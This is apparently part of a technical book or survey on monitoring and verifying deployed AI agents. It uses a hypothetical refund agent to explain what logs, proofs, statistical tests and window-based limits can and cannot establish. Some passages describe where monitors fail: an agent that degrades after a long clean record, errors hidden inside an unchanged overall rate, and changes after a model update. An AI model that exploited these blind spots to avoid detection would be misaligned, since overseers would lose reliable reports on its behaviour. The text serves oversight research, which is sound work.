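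A known end date also lets a finite record refute eventual recovery. Suppose the run ends at entry 1,000 and each repair takes one entry. If 30 wrong refunds are outstanding at entry 975, the agent can't repair them all in the 25 entries that remain. A known end date also turns the limit on the average into a cap on the total. Over 10,000 entries, an average of at most 0.01 means a total of at most 100.

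These arguments hold only if the agent itself has stopped. Suppose one wrong refund is outstanding at entry 1,000. If the agent has shut down, it will never repair the refund, and the log refutes eventual recovery. If an auditor has merely stopped reading the log, the agent may still repair the refund at entry 1,001. If a new version of the agent takes over the old one's open cases, the shop has to decide whether the log is a record of the old agent or of the refund service as a whole.

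If an agent shuts down and idle entries of cost 0 follow forever, its long-run average cost is 0 whatever it did before. An agent that wrongly pays $1,000 at each of its 1,000 entries and then stops therefore meets every limit on the long-run average. A shop with a known end date should instead limit the average over the T entries before that date.

### Proving a requirement instead of observing it

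A monitor checks a single trace, but a proof about a model covers every trace the model allows and can establish or refute requirements that no log could.

In model checking, a program searches a model for a trace that violates a requirement. For a liveness property in a finite model, that trace is typically a path to a cycle that the agent can repeat forever without doing what the property requires. In the three-state model, the agent can move from normal to overpaying and stay there, so a model checker would report a violation of eventual recovery without needing a log. This shows only that the model allows the behaviour, and the actual agent might always return to normal.

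To prove eventual recovery, the engineer could redesign the agent so that it pays no new refunds while a wrong one is outstanding, and repairs one wrong refund at every entry until none is left. The number of wrong refunds outstanding then falls by one per entry and can't go below zero, so the agent always recovers. This proof uses that number as a ranking function, a technique Boker and colleagues describe as heavier than the invariants that suffice for safety properties.

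The argument gets harder if the bank sometimes rejects a repair. The number outstanding then stays the same until the bank accepts one. The engineer also has to assume that the bank eventually accepts every repair the agent keeps retrying. The engineer can then still prove that the agent recovers, but not how long it will take.

Someone who can only run the agent and watch it can't get either result. For any finite set of observations, there could be another agent that behaves identically in all of them and differently afterwards. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes this precise even for runs with finitely many distinct contexts, where a context is what the agent has in front of it when it acts. A verifier that misses even one context can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one that behaves differently only in that context.

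Reading the agent's description removes this obstacle. The paper shows that a verifier can decide safety with polynomial memory if the run has fixed limits and the agent and its computing device both work in polynomial time. The computation could still take exponential time.

### What guaranteed-safe AI asks for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building AI systems around proofs of this kind. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the terms used here, the world model supplies the assumption and the specification is the property. The paper says it doesn't use "safety" in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a specification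 need not be something that a log could refute.

Guarantees of this kind are often probabilistic, so the length of the run matters. If the chance of failure at each step is at most ε, given no earlier failure, the chance of n steps without a failure is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% for 100,000, and it tends to 0 as n grows. The paper therefore considers deploying a system for a finite period, after which its operators either verify it again or shut it down.

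An end date makes the run finite, but renewal brings back part of the problem. If each of ten successive periods carries a 1% risk, the guarantee for all ten together is only about 90%, and it falls further with each renewal.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes verifying an agent continuously instead of once. As the agent updates its world model, it re-evaluates how well it meets the specification, given the model's uncertainty. If the margin gets too small, the verifier can require more data, refine the model or reject a risky update. For a delivery agent, a shift in traffic patterns could trigger this. The proposal is a research direction, and under it the guarantee can weaken while the agent is running.

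Such proofs are not yet possible for the most capable AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but says current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

The research programme most closely tied to the proposal, Safeguarded AI, has also changed its focus. Dalrymple directed it at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA (2025) explained that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its verification tools and would broaden the tools instead. By May 2026, Ammann had written in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers"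 seemed less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on verified software, hardware and infrastructure.

That thesis still relies on the kind of argument described above. Under it, AI systems would search for certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system has the desired property. A ranking function is a simple example. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is far easier, so people need to trust only the small checking program, the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects human scrutiny to concentrate on the last two.

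### When the model is wrong

A proof or verdict that relies on a model can be wrong if the model is wrong. The three-state model implies that a locked agent will lose $500 per entry forever. But the shop's manager could switch it off, or an engineer could rebuild the price list. Either would bring the cost back to 0, and the monitor's verdict that the log refutes the limit of 0.1 would be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses the wider worry that the world is too complex to model at all.

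The model doesn't have to be exact, however. It may include behaviour that the agent never shows, because a refutation still holds under any stricter assumption that allows the log. Extra behaviour can keep the monitor from reaching some verdicts, but it can't make a verdict wrong. A verdict can be wrong if the model leaves out something that the agent can do, such as recovering from the locked state.

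A monitor can sometimes detect such an omission. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", to refuted, confirmed and undecided. The monitor reports it when no trace allowed by the assumption fits the observations. For the three-state model, a cost of 0.5 followed by a cost of 0 would require the monitor to change its earlier "refuted" to "out-of-model".

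Here is one of their examples, adapted to the shop. Suppose the requirement is that an account check succeeds within the first ten minutes and no wrong refund occurs within the first twenty. The engineer assumes that no wrong refund can occur within ten minutes after a successful check. If checks succeed at minutes 0 and 10, the monitor can confirm the requirement at minute 10, even if the log doesn't record wrong refunds. Without the assumption, it would have to wait until after minute 20 and would need a log that records them.

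If the log records wrong refunds, it can also show that the assumption is false. Suppose checks succeed at minutes 5 and 15, and a wrong refund occurs at minute 22. The requirement holds because it covers only the first twenty minutes, but the log contradicts the assumption. Ammann lists a similar check among the programme's aims, in which incoming observations are compared with the mathematical model of the environment to reveal anomalies.

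Such checks work for assumptions that are themselves safety properties. The three-state model is one, because any trace that doesn't fit it contains a first step that the model forbids, and a log that includes that step refutes the model. No log can confirm the model, because an agent that has stayed locked for a million entries might still recover at the next one.

Other assumptions are as hard to check as the requirements they support. No log can refute the assumption that the bank eventually accepts every repair the agent keeps retrying. If the bank silently discards one repair forever, the proof of eventual recovery no longer applies to this agent, and a monitor checking both the requirement and the assumption will report "undecided" for each.

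## Statistical evidence about a long-run average

A model of the agent rules out some continuations of a log, while statistics relies on assumptions about how likely each one is. Suppose each entry in the refund agent's log is now one task, which scores 1 if the agent issues a wrong refund and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the agent issues a wrong refund with the same unknown probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks. The shop limits the long-run average score to 1%.

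The shop wanted to know whether this trace's average will end up above 1%, but no log can show that, because flawless tasks could follow. A statistical test instead assesses whether p, a property of the process that generates the trace, is above 1%. Strictly speaking, no log contradicts "p is at most 1%" either, since an agent with p = 0.5% could get 10,000 tasks in a row wrong. But that log would be so improbable if p were at most 1% that the shop can reject the claim and quantify the risk of being wrong.

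### When the process and the trace agree

If the tasks are independent and p never changes, the running average converges to p with probability 1. This is the strong law of large numbers, and it means that evidence about p is also evidence about the long-run average. Exceptions are possible, such as the trace in which every task goes wrong, but together they have probability 0.

The same holds without independence if the process is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the probabilities for any stretch of tasks don't depend on when the stretch begins. Ergodic means roughly that a run can't get stuck in one of several separate patterns of behaviour. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for Markov chains, processes in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If the chain can get from every state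 to every other and the expected time to return to each state is finite, then with probability 1 a run's long-run average equals the value for the process.

They also show that the expected error rate can differ from a run's long-run average. In an adaptation of their example, the shop picks one of two versions of the agent at random and uses it forever. One version never makes a mistake and the other errs on 2% of tasks. The expected error rate is 1%, but half the runs have a long-run average of 0 and the other half have 2%. With infinitely many states, the long-run average may not exist. One of their chains produces the pattern of doubling blocks whose running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

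### What 10,000 tasks can show

Suppose the agent has done 10,000 tasks and got 300 wrong, or 3%. Hoeffding's inequality says that if n independent costs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by d or more is at most

e^(−2nd²).

If p is 1%, the record exceeds it by d = 0.02, so the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8. The probability of a record this bad is then at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. If p is below 1%, the gap is wider and the bound is smaller. The shop can therefore reject the claim "p is at most 1%", and this rule would wrongly reject the claim for at most about one compliant agent in 3,000.

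The 0.0003 is not the probability that this agent complies, which could be much higher. If one of 10,000 agents breaks the limit, the rule could flag about three compliant agents along with that one, so most of the flagged agents would be compliant.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound here because it allows for any costs between 0 and 1. For tasks that either succeed or fail, Chernoff's sharper bound puts the probability below 10⁻⁵⁷. But even sharp bounds require long records when the gap is small. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so with an observed rate of 1.1%, it would take 4 million tasks to get the same bound of e⁻⁸.

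A record with no incidents also puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the agent errs with probability p on each task, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tasks the bound is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. Supporting a limit of one incident per million tasks would take about 3 million clean tasks, and no number of them would support the claim that p is exactly 0.

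### Checking after every task

The Hoeffding calculation assumes that the shop decided in advance to check the record once, after 10,000 tasks. A monitor checks the record after every task, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that if a conventional 5% test is applied at ten evenly spaced points as normally distributed data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

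If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* shows this with a fair coin and a monitor that puts a Hoeffding interval around the running average after every toss. Each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the probability that all of them do is 0. The interval's width after t tosses is proportional to 1/√t, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the average's largest deviations from the true value shrink slightly more slowly, so some interval eventually misses it.

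One remedy is to share out the permitted error. If the chance of error at step t is at most 6δ/(π²t²), the chances for all steps add up to no more than δ. A more economical method groups the steps into blocks of increasing length and shares out the error among the blocks. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for both kinds of interval when p is fixed. With 95% confidence and 300 errors in 10,000 tasks, they work out as follows:

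| Guarantee | Margin of error | Interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at this one check | 1.4 percentage points | 1.6% to 4.4% |
| Correct at every check, forever | 3.1 percentage points | 0 to 6.1% |

The wider interval includes 1%, so a monitor using it would not yet reject the limit. If the agent's error rate stayed at 3%, the monitor would reject the limit after about 24,000 tasks.

A test based on betting is much faster. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all of it at every step against the claim under test. Each bet is fair, meaning that it doesn't increase the expected wealth under any process that fits the claim. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability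 of a false alarm is at most α, however long the run.

For the refund agent, one fair bet multiplies the wealth by 3 after a wrong refund and by 97/99 after any other task. If p is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1, and if p is lower, it is less than 1. The wealth after 100 tasks depends only on the number of errors:

| Wrong refunds in the first 100 tasks | Wealth after task 100 |
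|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 35 |

If the agent makes five errors in its first 100 tasks, the monitor raises an alarm by task 100. If the agent errs on 3% of tasks, the alarm comes after an average of 230 to 310 tasks.

This bet works best against a rate of 3%, which the shop wouldn't know beforehand. The shop could divide its initial wealth among several bets, each suited to a different rate, because a mixture of fair bets is also fair. Kurečka and colleagues do this with a family of betting rules. They also prove that, for the models they study, if a monitor has a given limit on false alarms, some betting monitor with the same limit raises its alarm at least as early on every trace.

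The guarantee holds even if p varies, as long as the chance of a wrong refund on each task, given everything that happened before, is at most 1%. But an agent that errs on 3% of its first 10,000 tasks and never again will almost certainly, and rightly, set off the alarm, although its long-run average is 0. To conclude from an alarm that the long-run average exceeds 1%, the shop also has to assume that the agent stays the same.

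### Popper's rule for frequency statements

Karl Popper faced the same difficulty in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English translation 1959). He held that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation, and he interpreted probabilities as limiting frequencies. Physicists regularly test and reject statements about limiting frequencies, but no finite sequence of observations contradicts such a statement, so by Popper's own standard these statements seemed not to belong to science.

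His answer was a methodological rule that scientists should decide to treat extremely improbable outcomes as ruled out, and should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. One strange record isn't enough, because the effect has to be reproducible. If the agent errs on about 3% of tasks in each of several batches of 10,000, the shop should treat "p is at most 1%" as refuted, although logic doesn't compel it to.

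Howson and Urbach (1989) objected in *Scientific Reasoning* that extremely improbable events happen constantly. If p is exactly 1% for the refund agent, any specific sequence of 100 errors and 9,900 correct tasks has a probability below 10⁻²⁴³. This is far smaller than 0.0003, yet 100 errors in 10,000 tasks is just what one would expect from such an agent. Improbability alone therefore can't count against a claim.

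A test can meet part of this objection by fixing in advance a set of results, such as "at least 300 errors", that is improbable if the claim is true and much more probable if it is false. The betting test also compares probabilities, since the wealth from the bet above equals the log's probability at an error rate of 3% divided by its probability at 1%. For a log with 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, this ratio is about e⁻⁹², so the log is strong evidence for 1% over 3%, however improbable its exact order is.

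Howson and Urbach, who were Bayesians, thought that one also has to weigh how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The example of the one offender among 10,000 agents supports them, since the same alarm deserves less trust when offenders are rare. But a team that can't agree on those prior probabilities can still use a limit on false alarms, which doesn't require them.

### Monitors for one long run

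Most statistical checks of software sample many separate runs, but a deployed system has only one, and its steps often depend on each other. Henzinger and several co-authors have built monitors for this situation, mainly to check whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extended the approach to systems whose states are partly hidden. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* combines that work with an earlier monitor for visible states and adds intervals that are valid at all times.

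In the main example, a bank decides on loan applications from two groups. After each observation, the monitor outputs an interval for a measure of unequal treatment, such as the difference between the groups' approval rates.

If the system is a Markov chain and the monitor can see every state, repeated visits to a state are like repeated tosses of the same coin. What happens next has the same odds on each visit, regardless of what happened after earlier ones. The monitor can therefore record these outcomes and apply the same kind of interval as for independent tasks.

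If the monitor sees an applicant's group but not their credit score, part of the system's state is hidden, and the visible record may not behave like a Markov chain. The monitor then needs three further assumptions: the system starts in its long-run distribution, it doesn't move through its states in a fixed cycle, and its mixing time (roughly, the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering) has a known upper bound. According to the 2025 paper, the first assumption is reasonable for a system that has been running for a long time.

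An example from Cano and colleagues shows why the mixing time matters. One coin comes up heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and the system tosses the same coin for a very long time before switching. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But after 1,000 tosses of the first coin, a monitor that assumes a fixed rate would estimate the long-run share of heads at about 81% to 99%, even if it used an interval designed to be valid at all times.

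The price of allowing for dependence is steep. For a measure computed from single observations, a mixing-time bound of τ multiplies the number of observations needed for a given margin by 9τ, compared with Hoeffding's inequality. In a simulated loan system with 171 hidden states, the bound on τ was about 170,590, which makes the factor about 1.5 million:

| Measure in the loan example | Observations for a margin of 0.1 |
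|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of all decisions that are approvals for each group | About 4 billion |
| Difference between the groups' approval rates | About 1 trillion |

Estimating approval rates takes more data because the monitor has to divide one uncertain estimate by another. After about 700 million steps, the running estimate had nearly converged, but the 95% interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1.

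In a smaller example, a random walk on the corners of a cube, replacing a general upper bound of 205 steps on the mixing time with a bound of 7.45 steps specific to that walk made the intervals much narrower. Typical updates took well under a millisecond, so computing power was not an obstacle in any of the experiments.

The experiments used simulated Markov chains, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They also used only the narrower intervals, which are valid at each single check but not at all checks together. To use the method on a real agent, a shop would need to obtain a mixing-time bound. If the agent enters another mode of behaviour about once in a million tasks, a log of 10,000 tasks will probably contain no sign of it.

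### Limit monitoring

A monitor can also be designed to be correct only in the limit. *Monitoring Event Frequencies* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl, 2019) calls a monitor a limit monitor if, with probability 1, its output converges to the same value as the statistic it tracks. The output may be wrong at any particular step.

A monitor that only has to be right eventually can use much less memory than one that must be right at every step. To know at every step which kind of event has been the most frequent so far, a monitor in general needs a counter for each kind, which could mean more than 4 billion counters for internet addresses. The limit monitor in the paper uses four. It compares its current candidate with one challenger over the next ten events, keeps the more frequent of the two, picks a new challenger at random and repeats the comparison over eleven events, then twelve, and so on.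 Chance affects longer comparisons less, so the most frequent event eventually becomes the candidate and remains so. The proof assumes a finite Markov chain in which every state can be reached from every other.

The monitor's output never shows whether it has converged. Even if its answer has stayed the same for a million events, a challenger could still replace it. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* contrasts this guarantee, which holds only in the limit, with its own intervals, which come with a stated confidence after finitely many observations.

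The running average is a limit monitor for the long-run average, if that average exists. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) treats average response time this way, without assuming any probabilities. Its monitor outputs the average so far, which can rise and fall throughout the run. If the average never settles, the lower limit of the outputs still equals the lower long-run average, because the paper defines the property as that lower limit.

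*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) adds a measure of confidence for requirements such as eventual recovery. Fischer assumes that the system is an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states and that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The monitor builds a chain from the states and transitions seen so far and checks whether a run of that chain would meet the requirement. The probability that it would is always 0 or 1, so the monitor can report true or false at every step.

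The confidence is a lower bound on the ratio of the record's probability under the best-fitting chain to its highest probability under any chain that gives the opposite answer. Suppose the refund agent has been in the locked state for 1,000 entries, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If the state had an exit, the chance of the agent not taking it in 1,000 attempts would be at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The record is therefore at least 23,000 times more probable if the state has no exit, in which case the agent never recovers.

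An engineer no longer has to know in advance that the locked state is permanent, but does have to know the minimum probability. If a technician rebuilds the price list with a chance of one in a million per entry, the monitor will assign very high confidence to the wrong answer before the agent recovers. Fischer proves that, if the minimum probability is known, the verdict is eventually correct and the confidence then grows without bound. As with limit monitoring, any verdict may later change.

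### If the agent changes

All these conclusions about the long run depend on the future resembling the past. Cano and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, even a monitor that may sometimes be wrong can't narrow the range of possible long-run averages. A log with no errors could come from an agent that never errs or from one that will get every task wrong from some later point on. Their long-run error rates are 0% and 100%, so only the interval from 0 to 100% covers both.

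There are many reasons to doubt the assumption for deployed AI systems. If the shop updates the model after task 10,000, the clean record supports a bound of 0.03% for the old version and no bound for the new one. The customers can also change, for instance if fraudsters discover the agent. Cano and colleagues mention a bank that retrains its classifier on data it has collected, and decisions that change the pool of later applicants. An agent might also behave differently when it meets something new, such as a refund request much larger than any in the log.

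A monitor can handle some kinds of change in an agent's risk. If an engineer knows exactly how much each outcome raises or lowers that risk, the monitor can subtract those changes to estimate the risk at the start. It can then track the current risk and the average risk so far.

Past risk can be measured even if nobody knows how the risk changes. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model has predicted a system so far, which it calls "alignment". Its intervals are valid at all times and don't require the system to stay the same. The same technique can give the shop an interval for the average risk over the tasks already done. This average risk can differ from the average in the log, because an agent can take large risks and be lucky.

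Change detection can show that the agent changed. Suppose the 300 errors consist of 10 in the first 5,000 tasks and 290 in the next 5,000. If the rate had been constant, the probability of such an increase would be at most about one in six million by Hoeffding's inequality for two samples, provided the shop chose where to split the log before seeing it. The overall rate of 3% then describes neither half and would be a poor forecast.

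A long good record can delay a monitor's detection of a later rise in the error rate. With the bet described earlier, an agent that errs on exactly 1% of its first 10,000 tasks reduces the wealth to about e⁻⁹². If its error rate then rises to 3%, the monitor needs more than 7,000 further tasks to raise an alarm. A method that E. S. Page published in 1954 avoids this delay by, in effect, resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Repeated resets make a false alarm almost certain eventually, so the shop controls the average time between false alarms rather than the probability of ever raising one. With a threshold of 100,000, that average is at least 100,000 tasks for an agent that stays within the limit, and the monitor detects a jump to 3% within 1,000 tasks on average.

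A monitor that checks only an overall average can also miss a problem. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent moving along a line, where the model predicts that each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. An unexpected wind raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, the overall rate is 75%, which is within the predicted range, so a monitor has to separate the directions to find the problem. Similarly, a refund agent could get worse on large refunds and better on small ones without any change in its overall error rate. In tests on 925 monitoring tasks in 23 simulated environments, Kurečka and colleagues' monitors generally detected mismatches sooner than existing ones and made good use of extra information like the direction of a move.

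Similar methods can check whether a proof still applies to a deployed system. A supermartingale certificate is a probabilistic counterpart of the ranking function. It uses a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that checks for violations of these certificates while the system runs and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

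## Replacing an unrefutable requirement with a refutable one

The shop can conclude more from a log by using a model or statistical test, which assumes something about the future, or it can change the requirement instead. No log refutes "the agent repairs every wrong refund" or "the long-run average is at most 0.01" because neither sets a time by which anything must happen. Adding a number, such as a deadline, turns each into a safety property. The new requirement is stricter, so the choice of number matters.

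### Deadlines for repairs

Suppose the agent must repair every wrong refund within k entries. If it makes a wrong refund at entry n and hasn't repaired it by entry n + k, the first n + k entries are a bad prefix, because any later repair would miss the deadline. Every violation has such a prefix, so the requirement is a safety property.

A log can't confirm the requirement, since another wrong refund could always follow. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) shows that a log can both confirm and refute a requirement that covers only a limited period. In one of its examples, adapted to the shop, only wrong refunds made between hours 1 and 3 count, and the agent must repair each of them two to five hours later. By the first entry after hour 8, the log has either confirmed or refuted this requirement.

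A deadline in hours, unlike one counted in entries, requires the assumption that a log's timestamps grow beyond every limit. Otherwise, infinitely many entries could fit into one hour, at minutes 30, 45, 52.5 and so on, and the log would never reach a two-hour deadline. Amara and colleagues make this assumption, which guarantees an entry after the deadline. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) had already proposed defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time, to explain why a response within a fixed time behaves so much like a safety property. In practice, an agent is more likely to crash and stop writing entries. A separate clock that adds an idle entry every minute solves this problem.

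### Three limits on the average

For the average, each entry again scores 1 for a wrong refund (an incident) and 0 otherwise. A limit on the long-run average of these scores allows bad stretches of any length. *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints* (2024) gives the example of a system that costs $1,000 a day in the long run, which guarantees nothing about the average over any particular month. The shop could use one of these limits instead:

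- **Sliding window:** at most m incidents in any W consecutive entries.
- **Running average with a starting point:** the running average is at most c at every entry from entry n₀ on.
- **Allowance:** after n entries, the total is at most cn + b, for every n.

All three are safety properties, because the agent breaks the limit at a particular entry and the log up to that entry proves it.

Sliding windows are common in real-time computing. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) introduced a class of systems that may miss some deadlines, provided they do so in a known and predictable way. *SAW* (2020) describes the usual limit, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive runs of a task. Such limits are a compromise between hard deadlines, which a system must never miss, and soft ones, which it may miss any number of times. *Stability of Linear Systems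 under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) also considers limits on consecutive misses. A shop could allow ten incidents in any 1,000 entries, but never three in a row.

The limit on the running average applies only from entry n₀ onward, because a single wrong refund at entry 1 would make the average 100%. With c = 0.01 and n₀ = 2,000, the agent may have up to 20 incidents in its first 2,000 entries. The total never falls, so a 21st incident before entry 2,000 refutes the limit immediately. The limit is the same as requiring Sₙ ≤ c × max(n, n₀) for every n, where Sₙ is the running total.

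For the allowance, take c = 0.01 and b = 20, and suppose the agent makes a wrong refund at every entry. After 20 entries the total is 20, which is within the allowance of 20.2. After 21 entries the total is 21, which exceeds the allowance of 20.21, so the log refutes the requirement.

An agent that meets either of the other limits also stays within an allowance. Under the sliding window, the first n entries can be divided into blocks of W, with a shorter block at the end if any entries are left over. There are at most n/W + 1 blocks with at most m incidents each, so the total is at most (m/W)n + m. A limit of ten incidents in any 1,000 consecutive entries therefore implies an allowance with c = 0.01 and b = 10. The running average from entry n₀ on implies an allowance with b = c × n₀, because it keeps the total after n entries to at most c × max(n, n₀), and max(n, n₀) is never more than n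 + n₀.

### How close an allowance comes to the average

If a trace stays within an allowance, its long-run average is at most c. Dividing Sₙ ≤ cn + b by n gives

Sₙ/n ≤ c + b/n,

and b/n tends to 0 as n grows. The upper long-run average is therefore at most c, whatever b is.

The converse is almost true. Suppose the upper long-run average of a trace is strictly below c. By the definition of the upper average, the running average then stays at or below c from some entry N on, so Sₙ ≤ cn for every n ≥ N. Before entry N, the total is less than N, because each entry adds at most 1. The trace therefore stays within the allowance with b = N.

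Every trace with an upper average below c stays within the allowance for some slack b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no trace with an upper average above c stays within it for any b. The limit on the long-run average is thus nearly an "or" of infinitely many refutable requirements, one for each b. The shop has to pick one of them, because no log refutes the requirement if b is left open.

The "nearly" is needed because of traces whose upper average is exactly c. An agent that errs at every hundredth entry has an average of exactly 0.01 and stays within the allowance for every b. Suppose it also errs at the entry after each square number (2, 5, 10, 17 and so on). These extra errors become so rare that the average is still 0.01, but their number grows without limit. The log refutes b = 20 at entry 442 and b = 1,000 at entry 1,002,002, and it eventually refutes every other b, although the agent meets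 the limit on the long-run average.

This exception disappears if the agent has a model with finitely many states and every trace of the model meets the limit. Suppose the model has 50 states. Every cycle the agent can reach must average at most c, because the agent could repeat it forever. Cutting all the cycles out of a run leaves a path that visits no state twice, so it has at most 49 steps. Only those steps can push the total above cn, each by less than 1, so every trace stays within the allowance with b = 49.

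A similar result holds when an opponent controls part of what happens. Researchers study this as a game between a controller and its environment. The allowance becomes an energy objective, which requires that a resource never drop below zero. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Quantitative Games*, define this objective with an initial credit. For the refund agent, the credit is b, each clean entry adds 0.01 and each wrong refund subtracts 0.99. According to *Energy Structure of Optimal Positional Strategies in Mean Payoff Games* (2015), a controller can secure a long-run average of v exactly when some initial credit lets it win the energy game with v subtracted from every payoff.

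### Window mean-payoff objectives

An agent that behaves well builds up an unused allowance for errors. With c = 0.01 and b = 20, an agent with a million clean entries can make 10,121 wrong refunds in a row before the log refutes the requirement. Limiting the number of errors among recent entries avoids this.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) proposed a family of such limits, called window mean-payoff objectives, in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*. Their paper uses payoffs, where higher is better. For costs, a window opens at each entry and must close within ℓ entries. It closes as soon as the average cost since it opened, including the opening entry, is at most c.

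With c = 0.01, a window that opens at a clean entry closes at once. A window that opens at a wrong refund closes after 99 clean entries, which bring its average down to 1/100. If a second wrong refund occurs before then, the window needs 200 entries in total to close. When a window closes, every window that opened inside it has closed too, so a monitor only needs to follow the oldest open window.

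This differs from the sliding window above, which limits every stretch of exactly W entries. Here it is enough that some stretch of at most ℓ entries, starting at the given entry, has a low enough average. The family has five members:

| Objective | Requirement | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good window | The window that opens at entry 1 closes within ℓ entries | Yes |
| Direct fixed window | Every window closes within ℓ entries | Yes |
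| Fixed window | From some entry on, every window closes within ℓ entries | No |
| Direct bounded window | For some ℓ, every window closes within ℓ entries | No |
| Bounded window | For some ℓ, from some entry on, every window closes within ℓ entries | No |

A window that stays open for ℓ entries refutes the direct fixed objective, so this objective is a safety property. A violation can be certain much earlier. If ℓ = 2,000 and c = 0.01, no window that contains 21 incidents can close in time, so if an agent errs at every entry, the violation is again visible at entry 21.

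Any log can be followed by clean entries forever, and this continuation satisfies each of the last three objectives, so no log is a bad prefix for any of them. Every window that opens after the log closes immediately, which satisfies the fixed and the bounded objectives. The windows that opened during the log all close eventually too, and there are only finitely many of them, so the length of the longest can serve as the ℓ in the direct bounded objective.

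The direct fixed objective also prevents the agent from accumulating unused allowance. From any entry, the rest of the trace divides into windows that close, each with an average cost of at most c. A window that is still open can contain a total cost of at most cℓ, or it couldn't close in time. The total cost over any stretch of entries is therefore at most c times its length plus cℓ. With ℓ = 2,000, the slack cℓ is 20 from every starting point, so 21 wrong refunds in a row refute the requirement even after a million clean entries.

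All the objectives that cover more than the first window are stricter than the limit on the long-run average. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a trace can meet that limit and still fail all of them. A game from Chatterjee and colleagues' paper, adapted here to the shop, shows how. A wrong refund costs 1, its recovery counts as −1, and the limit on the average is 0. The bank returns the money after one entry the first time, two the second, three the third, and so on. The net total is always 0 or 1, so the long-run average is 0, but the windows take longer and longer to close.

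The loss can be small for a controller in a finite game. Bordais, Guha and Raskin (2019) report in *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* that if a controller can force a long-run average payoff of v, then for any positive margin it can, from some point on, force an average of v minus that margin within windows of some fixed length. But the window may have to be long. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some window length works in a game with 100 states and whole-number payoffs from −100 to 100, then a window of 990,099 steps is enough.

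Fixed windows also make it easier to design a controller. According to *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2023), an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a controller can meet a fixed-window objective with probability 1, even against an opponent and chance events, if the window isn't too long. At the time, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for long-run averages.

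### What the substitute costs

Every substitute rejects some traces that the original requirement accepts. An agent that makes 21 wrong refunds at the start and none afterwards breaks the allowance at entry 21, but its long-run average is 0. The monitor's verdict is correct about the allowance, but an auditor would be wrong to report it as a violation of the original limit, because breaking the allowance implies nothing about the long-run average.

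A looser bound produces fewer such alarms but delays the others. If the agent errs at a steady rate r above c, its error count exceeds the allowance after about b/(r − c) entries. With c = 0.01 and b = 20, this takes about 2,000 entries at an error rate of 2% and about 20,000 at 1.1%. Raising b to 200 makes both delays ten times as long.

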